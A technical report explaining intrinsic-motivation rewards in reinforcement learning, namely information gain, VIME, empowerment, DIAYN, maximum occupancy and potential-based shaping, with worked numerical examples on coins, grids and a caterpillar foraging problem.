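Learning progress measures improvement in the model's predictions, while *information gain* measures the change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced information gain in 1956 for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes it as widely used, including in the design of experiments.

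The agent starts with a list of the ways the world might work and a probability for each. The entropy of these probabilities, $H(\Theta)$, measures its uncertainty in bits. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far, the expected information gain of an action $a_t$ is

$$H(\Theta \mid h_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\Theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big],$$

the agent's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have after seeing the result. An agent that knows a coin is fair has nothing left to find out about how it works, so flipping it yields no information. With the trick coin, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has none after the first flip.

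Elmoznino and colleagues prove a simple relationship between the two quantities. For an agent that updates its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability,

$$\text{expected surprisal} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{entropy of the noise}.$$

All the surprise from the fair coin is noise, and all the surprise from the trick coin is information. A bent coin falls in between. If the agent considers every possible bias equally likely, the first flip has an expected surprisal of 1 bit, of which 0.28 is information about the bias and 0.72 is noise. The measures compare as follows, in bits except for squared error:

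| Measure | Fair coin, every flip | Trick coin, first flip | Trick coin, later flips | Bent coin, first flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Compression progress | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |

The compression figures count the bits needed to store the flips but not the model. Learning progress exceeds information gain for the bent coin because the new model is tested on the same flip it has just trained on. After one head, the predicted probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but part of that apparent improvement comes from having already seen the flip. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that learning progress never underestimates expected information gain in problems where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state.

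### VIME

To calculate information gain exactly, the agent has to revise the probability of every possible world after each observation. That is easy with two kinds of coin but usually impossible with a simulated robot. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates information gain with a *Bayesian neural network*, which represents each weight as a bell curve with a mean and a width, instead of a single number. A wide curve means that the data so far leave the weight's value uncertain.

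When the agent observes a transition, VIME estimates how the bell curves would shift if the network trained on it. The size of the shift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the old beliefs to the new ones:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_\theta p_{\text{new}}(\theta) \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}$$

For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum. The formula scores a single observation after it has been made. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that for an exact Bayesian learner, the average score over the possible observations equals the expected information gain. A transition that doesn't change the curves scores zero, however surprising it was.

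VIME divides each score by the median of recent scores, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the extrinsic reward. Houthooft and colleagues tested this on several control tasks that rewarded only success, such as getting the car out of the valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and those with VIME did much better. A table of visit counts would have been impractical on the larger tasks. For one of the walking robots, the state and action together consist of 26 numbers, so even with only ten bins per number the table would need $10^{26}$ entries.

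They also show that, in their approximation, compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two are nearly equal for small updates, and the experiments showed no significant difference between them.

### Telling noise from ignorance

Several newer methods avoid updating beliefs after every step. They train several dynamics models separately and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that expected information gain can be written as

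$$H[\text{average forecast}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each forecast}].$$

For the trick coin, one model might give heads a probability of 1 and another might give tails a probability of 1. Their average forecast is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate forecast has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 1 bit. For the fair coin, both models forecast 50–50, so the average and each separate forecast have an entropy of 1 bit, and the difference is 0. Separately trained networks only approximate a full set of beliefs, so in practice the difference is an estimate.

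The paper also proves that the information-gain bonus shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the agent's objective returns to the original task, provided that the noise follows a bell curve and the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. In a version of *Mountain Car* that was noisier at high speeds and near the valley floor, the estimated information gain fell towards zero during training, while prediction error levelled off well above zero. Agents that planned ahead using the information-gain bonus got out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. With a bonus for the forecast's total uncertainty, including noise, they succeeded in 8. Planning also mattered, since agents with the information-gain bonus that didn't plan ahead did no better than random in the version with constant noise.

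Elmoznino and colleagues compared surprisal with learning progress in the code-breaking game Mastermind. When the feedback was reliable, agents trained on surprisal did almost as well as possible. When one colour scrambled the feedback, these agents did worse than random guessing, while agents trained on learning progress still did well. The prediction model was a *sequence model*, which adapts to new data as it reads them. It needs no retraining, so the rewards take much less computation. However, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in general environments, where each state depends on the one before, no reward based on a finite number of such a model's predictions always matches information gain.

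A bonus that does not reward noise can still fade too soon. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers tasks with a fixed reward function and finds that information gain shrinks roughly as $1/N$ with the number of visits. To keep the agent trying an action, the bonus has to offset the agent's possible underestimate of that action's value, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Unless the designer increases the weight of the bonus over time, there is a fixed chance that the agent gives up on the best action. Kolter and Ng found the same weakness in count bonuses of $1/N$.

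### Why information runs out

Let $H_0$ be the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs and $H_t$ the entropy it expects to have left after $t$ observations. The expected gain from observation $t$ is $H_{t-1} - H_t$, so the total over $T$ observations is

$$(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{T-1} - H_T) = H_0 - H_T \le H_0.$$

The terms in the middle cancel. The total can't exceed $H_0$, because the entropy of a list of possibilities is never negative. An agent with ten trick coins starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information from them, however many times it flips them. An agent rewarded for surprisal gets 10 bits every time it flips ten fair coins.

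In Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about whether and when the alarm will ring. Over an endless run, every policy gains exactly 2 bits in total, even one that never checks at the start, since its agent learns the answer by waiting.

The limit applies to the expected total, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that a trick coin has two heads. Its initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, but if the coin comes up tails, the divergence between its old and new beliefs is 6.6 bits. This result is so rare that the average divergence is still 0.08 bits.

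The limit is also no use if the initial entropy is infinite, as it is for the bent coin, whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. The agent can always learn the bias to another decimal place, so its total information gain keeps growing, but very slowly. It can expect to gain about 2.7 bits from the first 100 flips and 6 bits from the first 10,000. The expected total surprisal over the same flips is about 75 bits and 7,220 bits.

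Practical methods can also lose this property because of how they scale the reward. VIME divides information gains by their running median, which shrinks as the gains do, so a typical bonus stays about the same size even when the agent is learning very little.

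## How does empowerment measure control over the future?

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, unlike the rewards described so far, which depend on what it has seen or learned. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a way to rate situations when an agent has no particular goal. They drew partly on the board game Othello, where, other things being equal, a player should prefer positions that leave more moves open. They suggested that money and social status are useful because they also keep options open.

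Control depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, rather than on how many actions it has available. A hundred buttons that all do the same thing give an agent no control, while two actions that reliably lead to different outcomes let it choose between two futures. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore borrowed a measure from information theory of how much information a communication line can carry.

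### From actions to bits

Suppose an observer sees where an agent ends up and tries to work out which actions it took. The *mutual information* between the actions and the final state is how many bits the observer learns about the actions on average. If four actions lead to four different places and the agent picks each equally often, the observer learns 2 bits. If all four lead to the same place, the observer learns nothing. The observer also learns nothing if the agent always picks the same action, because that action was already certain.

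Mutual information therefore depends on how the agent behaves. *Channel capacity* doesn't, because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve. The *n-step empowerment* of a state $s$ is the capacity from the next $n$ actions to the state that follows them:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions $p$ on sequences of $n$ actions. With $A$ standing for the whole sequence, the mutual information is

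$$I(A; S_{t+n}) = H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

The distribution that achieves the maximum is hypothetical. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that the agent only calculates how it could affect the world. An agent sitting still in the middle of a room has the same empowerment as one about to sprint across it. To turn empowerment into a reward, the designer scores each state by its empowerment and trains the agent to reach states with high scores.

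### Empowerment on a grid

If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. This is because the actions fully determine the final state, and the agent could choose them so that every reachable state was equally likely.

Klyubin and his co-authors used a grid with five actions: a move in each of four directions, and staying put. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, the scores are as follows:

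| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 36 cells, 5.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |
| Sealed in one cell | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

On the open floor, the 25 possible sequences of two actions reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same place, such as left-then-up and up-then-left. An agent that has been switched off scores zero, like the sealed agent, because no choice of action makes any difference. Klyubin and his co-authors also treat death as zero empowerment.

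They also put a box on the floor and calculated five-step empowerment around it. An immovable box lowered the score nearby from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it blocked some routes. A box that the agent could push raised the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could then choose the box's final position as well as its own. This gain disappeared when the agent could not sense the box's position, even though it could still push the box.

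Empowerment therefore depends on what the designer counts as the future state. A companion paper, *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The book ends up the same, but the reader feels a different hand move, so these are one option if the future state includes only the book and two if it also includes what the reader feels. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor", a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

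A badly chosen sensor makes the measure useless. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent whose sensors record every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so every place gets the same score. On the five-action grid, two-step empowerment would be $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits everywhere, even in the sealed cell.

Empowerment scores also depend on the number of steps considered. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step scores ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflected only the walls next to the agent. Ten-step scores ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be higher in cells that were closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. Over 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so every cell would score $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

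### What randomness does to the score

Suppose the state also includes a lamp that turns on or off at random at each step. On the open floor, the uncertainty about the next state rises from 2.32 bits to 3.32. Knowing the agent's action still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so one-step empowerment remains 2.32 bits. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves more generally that features the agent can't control add nothing to an empowerment objective.

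This makes the noisy television less attractive. If the button switches to one of eight other channels at random, each press earns 3 bits of surprisal. An agent that can only press the button or leave it alone has 1 bit of empowerment, even with eight thousand channels, because it controls only whether the picture changes. Similarly, the display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment shows a digit that the agent chooses and a colour that it doesn't. Whenever the display is due to update, empowerment is 1 bit if the display is on and zero if it is off.

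Noise in the agent's own actions lowers its empowerment. If one action in ten on the open floor is replaced by a random choice from the five, one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 1.76. It falls to 0.55 bits if half the actions are replaced, and to zero if all are. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore prefer dry ground to slippery ice, even if both lead to the same places.

### How programs calculate it

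With noise, counting reachable states is no longer enough, because several actions can lead to the same state with different probabilities. In small worlds, researchers use the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which works as follows:

1. Start with every sequence of actions equally likely.
2. For each sequence, measure how far its distribution of outcomes differs from the average over all sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
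3. Raise the probability of the sequences whose outcomes stand out most, lower the others, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the mutual information stops rising.

In the corner of the grid, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is: staying put and walking into either wall. If all five are equally likely, the agent stays in the corner three fifths of the time, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The first update lowers the probability of each of these three actions to 1/9 and raises that of the other two to 1/3 each. The agent is then equally likely to end up in any of the three cells, which gives the full 1.58 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that one update is always enough when each action has a definite result. Noisy environments generally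 need more updates.

Empowerment is hard to compute many steps ahead because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, stopped at five steps for this reason, although their world was only five cells by five. Their empowerment agent settled around one food source because the other was too far away to be included in its calculations.

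Mohamed and Rezende replaced the enumeration with neural networks. One network proposes sequences of actions. Another, the *decoder*, looks at the starting and final states and guesses which sequence connected them. If $q$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the true sequence, then

$$I(A; S_{t+n}) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S_{t+n})].$$

For one step on the open floor, with the five actions equally likely, a decoder that is always certain of the right action gives the exact answer, 2.32 bits. A decoder that assigns the right action a probability of 0.9 each time gives 2.17 bits. Apart from sampling error, a poor decoder can therefore make the estimate of empowerment too low but not too high.

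They compared this estimate, which used only images as input, with exact values in rooms of up to 400 states. Both estimated and exact empowerment were highest at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room case, the correlation between the estimated and exact values was 1.00 to two decimal places.

They then tried worlds with too many states to enumerate. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, lava gradually flooded a maze, and the agent built a wall across a corridor to keep it out. No reward was specified for keys or lava. The agent planned only one action ahead, but each empowerment score reflected what the agent could do in the following five steps.

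Many practical methods instead measure the mutual information under the actions an agent actually tends to take. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *on-policy empowerment* and notes that it can't exceed true empowerment. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate it from text by training networks to distinguish the futures that followed an action from futures taken from other runs. In small games where they could also calculate the quantity directly, their estimates had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one shut in by boxes it could push scored higher still.

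This version is convenient for evaluating agents, but it depends on which options an agent uses as well as which it has. Its value cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's actions, so an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, even on an open floor and even if that action is the best one.

Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes all $n$ actions in advance, which is called *open-loop* empowerment. Suppose the agent waits one step, then a coin toss decides whether the two levers controlling a door work normally or are swapped, and only the door is visible at the end. If the agent must choose its lever before the toss, it can't control the door and has zero empowerment, but if it sees the toss first, it has 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) prefers the *closed-loop* version, which lets later actions respond to what the agent sees,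 and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version to compare empowerment with a measure of human power. Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most situations and the closed-loop one to need much more computation.

### Skills that can be told apart

Empowerment has two close relatives that also reward variety. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train an agent to develop a set of different skills without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN for short, gives the agent a randomly chosen label $z$ at the start of each episode. The agent behaves according to that label throughout, while a second network, the *discriminator*, tries to guess the label from each state the agent visits. The reward is

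$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and $p(z)$ is how often the program picks it. With eight equally likely labels, the agent earns 3 bits in a state that gives its label away, and nothing in a state that leaves the discriminator guessing evenly. Both networks improve together, so each skill drifts towards places that the others don't visit. The agent also earns a small bonus for acting randomly, which pushes the skills further apart, since a skill that wanders needs more space if the discriminator is to keep recognising it.

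Simulated robots trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips. Some of their skills consisted of falling over. On a simple grid, the ideal solution divides the cells evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in each of its cells.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest viewing DIAYN's objective as empowerment for an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. But DIAYN uses every state along the way, not just the last one, and keeps the skill labels equally likely instead of searching for the distribution that carries the most information. An earlier method that adjusted the probabilities soon sampled only a handful of skills, because skills that were already the most distinct got most of the practice.

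More importantly, DIAYN rewards a state for showing which skill the agent is using, not for leaving it many options. If one skill takes the agent into a cell that locks behind it, and no other skill goes there, the discriminator will identify that skill with certainty. The agent then earns the full 3 bits at every step, although its empowerment is zero. It can even collect the bonus for randomness by walking into the walls. The set of skills is varied, but any one skill may trap the agent.

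### Keeping busy

The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards an agent for behaving in varied ways for as long as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A_t \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big],$$

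where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. One term measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are, and the other how unpredictable their results are. An agent that dies can do only one thing from then on, so it earns nothing more. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as turning the usual picture upside down, because food and other rewards become a means to keep moving.

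Empowerment subtracts $H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the randomness that remains once the action is known, whereas the maximum occupancy formula adds it if $\beta$ is above zero. The table compares the highest one-step values, in bits, on the grid. On the "scrambled floor", every action takes the agent to one of five cells at random.

| Situation | Empowerment | Entropy of actions | Entropy of results |
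|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Sealed cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled floor | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The column for actions assumes that the agent can't attempt a blocked move. If it can, choosing at random among its five actions gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, even in the sealed cell. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because it counts only actions that lead to different results.

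Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the scrambled floor in a world of four rooms, one of which moved the agent at random. Agents with a larger $\beta$ were more attracted to that room. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get to food from it.

They also compared the two objectives. In the four rooms without noise, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of one room and that room's food source, while the maximum-occupancy agent visited all four rooms. In a task of controlling a cart with a pole hinged to it, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, where it could push the pole either way, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side.

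The comparison isn't quite even, because the empowerment agents moved greedily towards the best state within reach, while the maximum-occupancy agents planned for the long run. Better planning might have taken the empowerment agents further, but it would not have made them playful. Maximum occupancy rewards an agent for doing many different things, but empowerment only rewards being able to do them, so an empowerment agent gains nothing by varying its behaviour once it reaches the best state.

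### Whether the past matters

Empowerment need not depend on the agent's history. In the earlier example of a corridor between a kitchen and a study, an agent that can stay put or enter either room has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of one-step empowerment, whether it is on its first visit or its hundredth. If the designer knows how the environment works and the agent can see the whole state, a program could calculate the empowerment of every state before training and store the results in a table.

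An agent's estimate of empowerment depends on its history if it calculates the estimate from a model it is still learning. Suppose a new agent's model treats the door of the study as a solid wall. The agent estimates the corridor's empowerment at 1 bit, for staying put or entering the kitchen. Once it finds that the door opens, its estimate rises to 1.58 bits, although the corridor has not changed. The decoder in Mohamed and Rezende's method and the discriminator in DIAYN also change during training, so the rewards in these methods depend on the past too. Unlike a novelty bonus, the corridor estimate stops depending on history once the model is accurate, and it stays at 1.58 bits.

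The past can also matter when part of the state is hidden, even if the agent knows the rules. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) distinguishes "objective" empowerment, calculated from the true state, from "subjective" empowerment, calculated from what the agent has sensed so far. The two are the same if the agent can sense everything. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, whose agents couldn't see from a distance whether a food source was full, score each combination of visible state and belief. The belief then contains all the history the calculation needs.

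In a simple example, two buttons open two doors. The wiring is either straight or crossed, with equal probability, and the agent can't see which. An agent that has just arrived can open a particular door only by luck, so its subjective empowerment is zero. An agent in the same position that has tried a button and remembers the result has 1 bit of subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment is 1 bit for both agents, so it rewards neither for finding out how the buttons are wired.

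## Is each reward about states, histories or beliefs, and does its influence fade?

A designer can turn any history-dependent reward into a Markov reward by making the history part of the state. In the earlier example of first-visit rewards for a kitchen and a study, moving from the corridor into the kitchen gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0 after that. If the state also lists the rooms visited so far, "in the corridor, nothing visited" and "in the corridor, kitchen visited" become different states, and moving into the kitchen always gives 1 from the first state and 0 from the second.

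This works for every reward described so far, because the full history contains everything that a reward calculated from the agent's past can depend on. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the state. The drawback is that the number of states can become very large. The corridor example has three locations and four possible lists of visited rooms, so it has at most 12 states. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 locations, but the number of possible lists of visited cells has 309 digits.

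### Showing the agent its own record

Most bonuses need only a summary of the past. SOFE ("stationary objectives for exploration"), a method by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, gives the policy only the summary that the bonus uses. This is a map of visit counts for a count bonus and the matrix of earlier vectors for the elliptical bonus. The program must be able to update the summary from its previous value and the latest step alone. SOFE changes only the policy's input, not the reward formula.

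In mazes of 32 by 32 cells, agents that could see their visit counts generally explored more than agents that received the same bonus but couldn't see the counts. One maze had a goal that took 75 coordinated moves to reach. Agents with no bonus never reached it, and three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have tracked the counts itself, but it still did better when given them.

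The results were more mixed on *DeepSea*, a grid in which the agent must move right at every step to reach a reward. The competing method trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. On the largest grid, the best SOFE agent scored 0.42, though its score varied widely, and the best agent from the competing method scored 0.10. On the second-smallest grid, SOFE scored 0.78 and the competing method 0.95. The choice of learning algorithm sometimes mattered more than the choice of method.

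Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave trained agents a false record that marked every cell except one as visited, and the agents headed for the remaining cell. The maze and the formula were unchanged, so the record alone determined where the agents went. At any one moment, an agent with a goal about histories can behave exactly like one with the goal of reaching a particular place.

### Planning to learn

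Unlike a map of visit counts, a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, or BAMDP, contains what the agent has learned about how its world works. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses BAMDPs to analyse intrinsic rewards. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, but it starts with a probability for each candidate. A BAMDP state is a pair $\langle s_t, h_t \rangle$ of the physical state and everything the agent has observed so far. This history determines the current probability of each candidate, so one can also think of the pair as a physical state and a set of beliefs. An agent that learns something moves to a new BAMDP state even if it stays where it is. A policy for the BAMDP specifies what to do after every possible series of observations, so it is a complete learning algorithm.

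In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating earns a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10 per cent chance of having food worth 150 per step, and otherwise has none. Moving between the plants subtracts 5 from the reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. The caterpillar can find out whether the bush has food only by going there and trying to eat.

If it stays on the weed forever, its return is $21/(1-0.95) = 420$. If it goes to the bush, it can stay when it finds food and come back when it doesn't. The expected return from that plan is

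$$-5 + 0.95\left[0.1 \cdot \frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\left(-5 \cdot 0.95 + 0.95^2 \cdot \frac{21}{0.05}\right)\right] \approx 600,$$

so the best plan is to look. Many standard learning algorithms behave more like a caterpillar that picks the best fixed policy under its current beliefs and doesn't take into account that it will revise them. For that caterpillar, moving to the bush for good is worth 280 and staying on the weed is worth 420, so it never finds out what the bush offers.

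The first caterpillar has no curiosity bonus and explores only because the information might lead to more food. If it cared less about the future, it would stay put. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, staying is worth 105 and looking is worth about 101. An intrinsic reward for information, by contrast, rewards the agent for learning even when the answer can't help it get food.

### Does a goal about histories predict anything?

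One can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour, even walking into a wall forever, so knowing only that an agent has a goal about histories does not help predict what it will do.

One can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour after seeing it. The rewards in this report avoid this problem because each is a short formula written down before the agent acts. Suppose an agent chooses which of ten rooms to enter, ten times. Of the ten billion possible sequences, only 3,628,800 (about one in 2,756) visit every room and earn the maximum first-visit bonus. An agent that enters the kitchen twice and never enters the study doesn't maximise that bonus.

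This answer requires the designer to fix the details in advance, including what counts as the same place, because an observer who can choose the definition afterwards can explain almost any behavior. For example, an agent that enters the kitchen ten times is rewarded for one first visit if only its location counts, but for ten if each observation also includes the time on the kitchen clock.

The formula also needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, the agent can start by inspecting a machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring but leaves its display switched off. If it doesn't inspect, it keeps the display but loses the chance to inspect later. Over any fixed run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises their count bonus skips the inspection. Over an endless run, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average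 of zero per step, so neither measure rules out any behaviour. The expected total of undiscounted information gain is also the same for every policy, so it doesn't rule out any behaviour either. With any discounting, information gain favours inspection.

### What each reward ranks

The table groups the rewards by what their formulas rank. The last column lists what a designer would have to add to the physical state to make each reward Markov.

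| Reward | What it ranks | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Count, first-visit and pseudo-count bonuses; random network distillation (RND) | The record of visits | Counts, density model or predictor's weights |
| State entropy | How evenly the record is spread | Share of time in each state |
| Prediction error | The errors of a model | Model's weights |
| Learning progress and compression progress | The improvement of a model | Model's weights and, for compression, the stored data |
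| Information gain | The agent's beliefs | Beliefs |
| Empowerment, calculated from the true state | The physical state | Nothing |
| Empowerment, calculated from what the agent has sensed | The physical state and beliefs | Beliefs |

RND could go in two rows, because its reward is also a model's error, but that error mostly reflects how often the agent has seen similar observations.

Rewards that depend on beliefs can still rank those beliefs differently. Viteri and colleagues compare two ways of learning about four unknown bits. One reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is higher for the first, by 4 bits to 3, because its undiscounted total depends only on how much uncertainty is left at the end. A reward for the total change in the agent's probabilities is higher for the second, even though the agent learns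 less. Each of the three steps changes the probabilities by 1, for a total of 3, while learning all four bits at once changes them by 1.875.

### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues classify intrinsic rewards differently, by the kind of useful hint each gives to a learner. They divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts:

$$V^*(\langle s_t,h_t\rangle) = \underbrace{V^*(\langle s_t,h_t\rangle) - V^*(\langle s_t,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(\langle s_t,h_0\rangle)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

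Here $V^*$ is the highest expected return from the task, and $h_0$ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's position would be worth if the agent had only its initial beliefs. The *value of information* is how much the agent's observations change that worth.

For a caterpillar placed at the bush with no new information, the value of opportunity is 637. If it then finds food, its position is worth 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it finds nothing, its position is worth 394, and the value of information is −243 because the bad news lowers the return it can expect. The expected value of information over the two outcomes is still positive, at about 18, because the caterpillar can act on what it learns.

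Lidayan and colleagues treat count bonuses, prediction error, information gain and rewards for distinct skills as hints about the value of information. These hints can be wrong. For example, the next picture on a noisy television is surprising, but it has no value if it can't help the agent do its task. Information gain has a similar weakness in a world full of irrelevant things to learn.

They give empowerment a mixed role, based on another way of writing its mutual information for a single action:

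$$I(s';a \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s,s').$$

In their account, the first term encourages the agent to try varied actions, which gives some indication of the value of information. The second penalises states in which actions stop having predictable effects, which is a sign of low opportunity. This helps explain why an agent in an experiment by Mohamed and Rezende hid from a predator in a small corner of a room. The agent still has some control in the corner, but would have none if the predator caught it.

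Empowerment is less closely linked to information than this suggests, because an agent can have many actions available without learning from them. An agent that already knows everything about its world still scores highly on the first term when its actions have distinct effects. Empowerment may be a useful hint for a learner that hasn't explored enough, but its exact formula still ranks physical states.

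### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A hint is most useful if it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that does this. The designer gives each state a number, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, and pays the agent

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential-based shaping*. Suppose that there is no discounting, the kitchen has a potential of 3 and the corridor has a potential of 0. Entering the kitchen pays 3 and leaving it costs 3, so going back and forth earns nothing.

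The proof adds up the bonuses along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Without the minus term, a bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles because it collected the bonus while approaching the goal and received no penalty for moving away.

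Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with those potentials in its initial value estimates. The potentials are a first guess that experience can correct, which is another way to see why they are safe.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the MDP, only a potential-based bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a particular MDP, other bonuses can be harmless too, such as an extra reward for a move that was already the best one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmless bonuses that are not potential-based exist in every non-trivial environment.

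If an episode stops after $N$ steps, the sum also contains $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$, which the agent can influence through the state where it finishes. A common remedy is to set the final potential to zero.

### Potentials over histories

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend on the physical state, so it doesn't directly apply to a bonus for novelty or knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues extend it to Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes (BAMDPs), where the potential $\phi(h)$ can depend on the whole history. They prove that a bonus leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged in every BAMDP if and only if it has the form $\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)$.

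The "if" part uses the same cancellation as before. For the "only if" part, the proof takes a bonus that isn't of this form and constructs a small problem with two actions. The bonus favours one action by $\Delta$ and the real reward favours the other by $\Delta/2$, so the agent chooses the wrong action.

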